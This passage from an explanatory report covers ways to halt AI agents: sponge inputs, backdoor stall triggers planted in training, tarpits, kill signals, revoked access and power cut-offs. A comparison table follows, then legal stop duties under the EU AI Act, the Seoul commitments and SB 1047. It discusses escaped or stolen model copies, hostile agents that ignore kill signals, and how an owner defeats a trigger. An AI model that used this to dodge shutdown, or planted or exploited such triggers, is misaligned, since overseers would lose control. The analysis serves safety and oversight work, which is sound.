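An operator is better placed than most attackers to stall an agent this way, since it may have the model's parameters and can put text directly into the agent's context. With such access, LoopLLM's prompts filled most of the permitted output on open models. But the stall ends when the reply reaches the output cap. At 50 tokens a second, a reply of 16,384 tokens keeps the agent busy for about five and a half minutes, after which its software makes the next call. Meanwhile, programs that the agent started earlier keep running, the operator pays for the wasted tokens, and other users of the server have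 less memory. The stall also leaves pages of gibberish in the context, which may make the agent's next action harder to predict.

Anyone who can put text into the agent's context in this way can almost always suspend its software too. Suspension works immediately, uses no tokens and doesn't depend on how the model responds, so an operator seems to have no reason to prefer a sponge input in ordinary situations.

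The one real advantage of a stall trigger planted during training is that it is copied along with the model's parameters. If someone steals the model, or a copy escapes to another machine, the developer can't suspend that copy but might still get the trigger into its input, for instance through a web page. The backdoors that Gao and colleagues planted in chat models and agents suggest this is technically possible.

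But a thief can defend against this quite easily. A low output cap makes each stall short, and a filter can remove the trigger phrase once someone notices it. Further fine-tuning might erase the reaction. A stolen copy would be easier to control if the model resisted fine-tuning or ran only on particular hardware, but Barnett and colleagues give both ideas their lowest rating for readiness.

The trigger would also endanger the developer's own customers. Anyone who learned the phrase could put it in an email or on a website and stall every agent that read it. The phrase would be hard to keep secret once the developer had used it in an emergency, and the developer couldn't change it without retraining the model and replacing all the copies in use. Vermeer sees the same weakness in a kill switch for digital vermin.

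If a developer wants a hidden trigger at all, it would be better for the trigger to make the model stop immediately than write endlessly. Training would raise the probability of the stop token after the trigger instead of lowering it, and each use would take almost no computation. However, some agent software calls the model again when it gets an empty answer, so even this trigger could cause a loop.

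### The brakes compared

In this table, the ratings for sponge inputs and stall triggers are inferences. The rows on tarpits and kill signals summarise the tests against hostile agents.

| Brake | Access needed | Speed | Certainty | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Control of the model calls | After the remaining steps, or at the next call if cancelled | High for model calls, none for programs already running | Unfinished tasks |
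| Throttling | Control of model or tool calls | Takes effect at once, but the harm continues | Low unless someone reacts in time | Delays, records locked for longer |
| Revoked credentials or network access | Control of accounts or the firewall | Seconds for the network, up to an hour or more for some credentials | High for the routes cut, none for others | Failures in programs that share the access |
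| Suspended process or virtual machine | Control of the operating system or host | Seconds or less | High on that machine | Half-finished actions, broken connections |
| Power off | Control of the machine or building | Seconds to minutes | Very high on that machine, none elsewhere | Lost memory, outages for other users |
| Tarpit or decoy | Control of a system the agent visits | Once the agent takes the bait | From no effect to no break-ins, depending on the design | Running costs, trapped honest visitors |
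| External kill signal | Control of a page the agent reads | When the agent reads it | Under half of hostile agents on average | Stops many legitimate agents |
| Sponge input for one's own agent | Control of the agent's input | During the next reply | Low, ends at the output cap | Wasted tokens and memory, garbled context |
| Planted stall trigger | Control of training and a way to deliver the phrase | When the model reads the phrase | Low against an owner who caps output or retrains | Permanent weakness in every copy |
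| Shutdown of widely spread copies | Government powers, probably in many countries | Unknown | Low, perhaps impossible | Severe damage to power, communications or trade |

The most reliable brakes require the most direct access to the system, so an operator has to arrange that access before deploying the agent. A company that rents both its model and its agent software may be able to revoke a password but not suspend the agent.

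### Legal duties to be able to stop a system

The EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them. It mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Cutting the power may not be enough, since it can leave actions half finished. Organisations that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

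"High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, so an agent that writes software or does research will often fall outside it. Most of these duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for most of the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

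Different rules apply to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't explicitly require a stop button from them. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and its powers to enforce these rules date from August 2026. Withdrawing a model from the market takes much longer than suspending an agent.

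In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The commitments cover whether to build or release a model, and include nothing as specific about stopping an agent that is already running. Some press reports still called them a kill switch, and Lee and colleagues cite them as a call for ways to halt AI while it runs. The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator enforces them.

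A California bill, SB 1047, came closer to requiring an emergency brake. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down all the copies they controlled, but not copies that had left their control. Developers would also have had to take into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.
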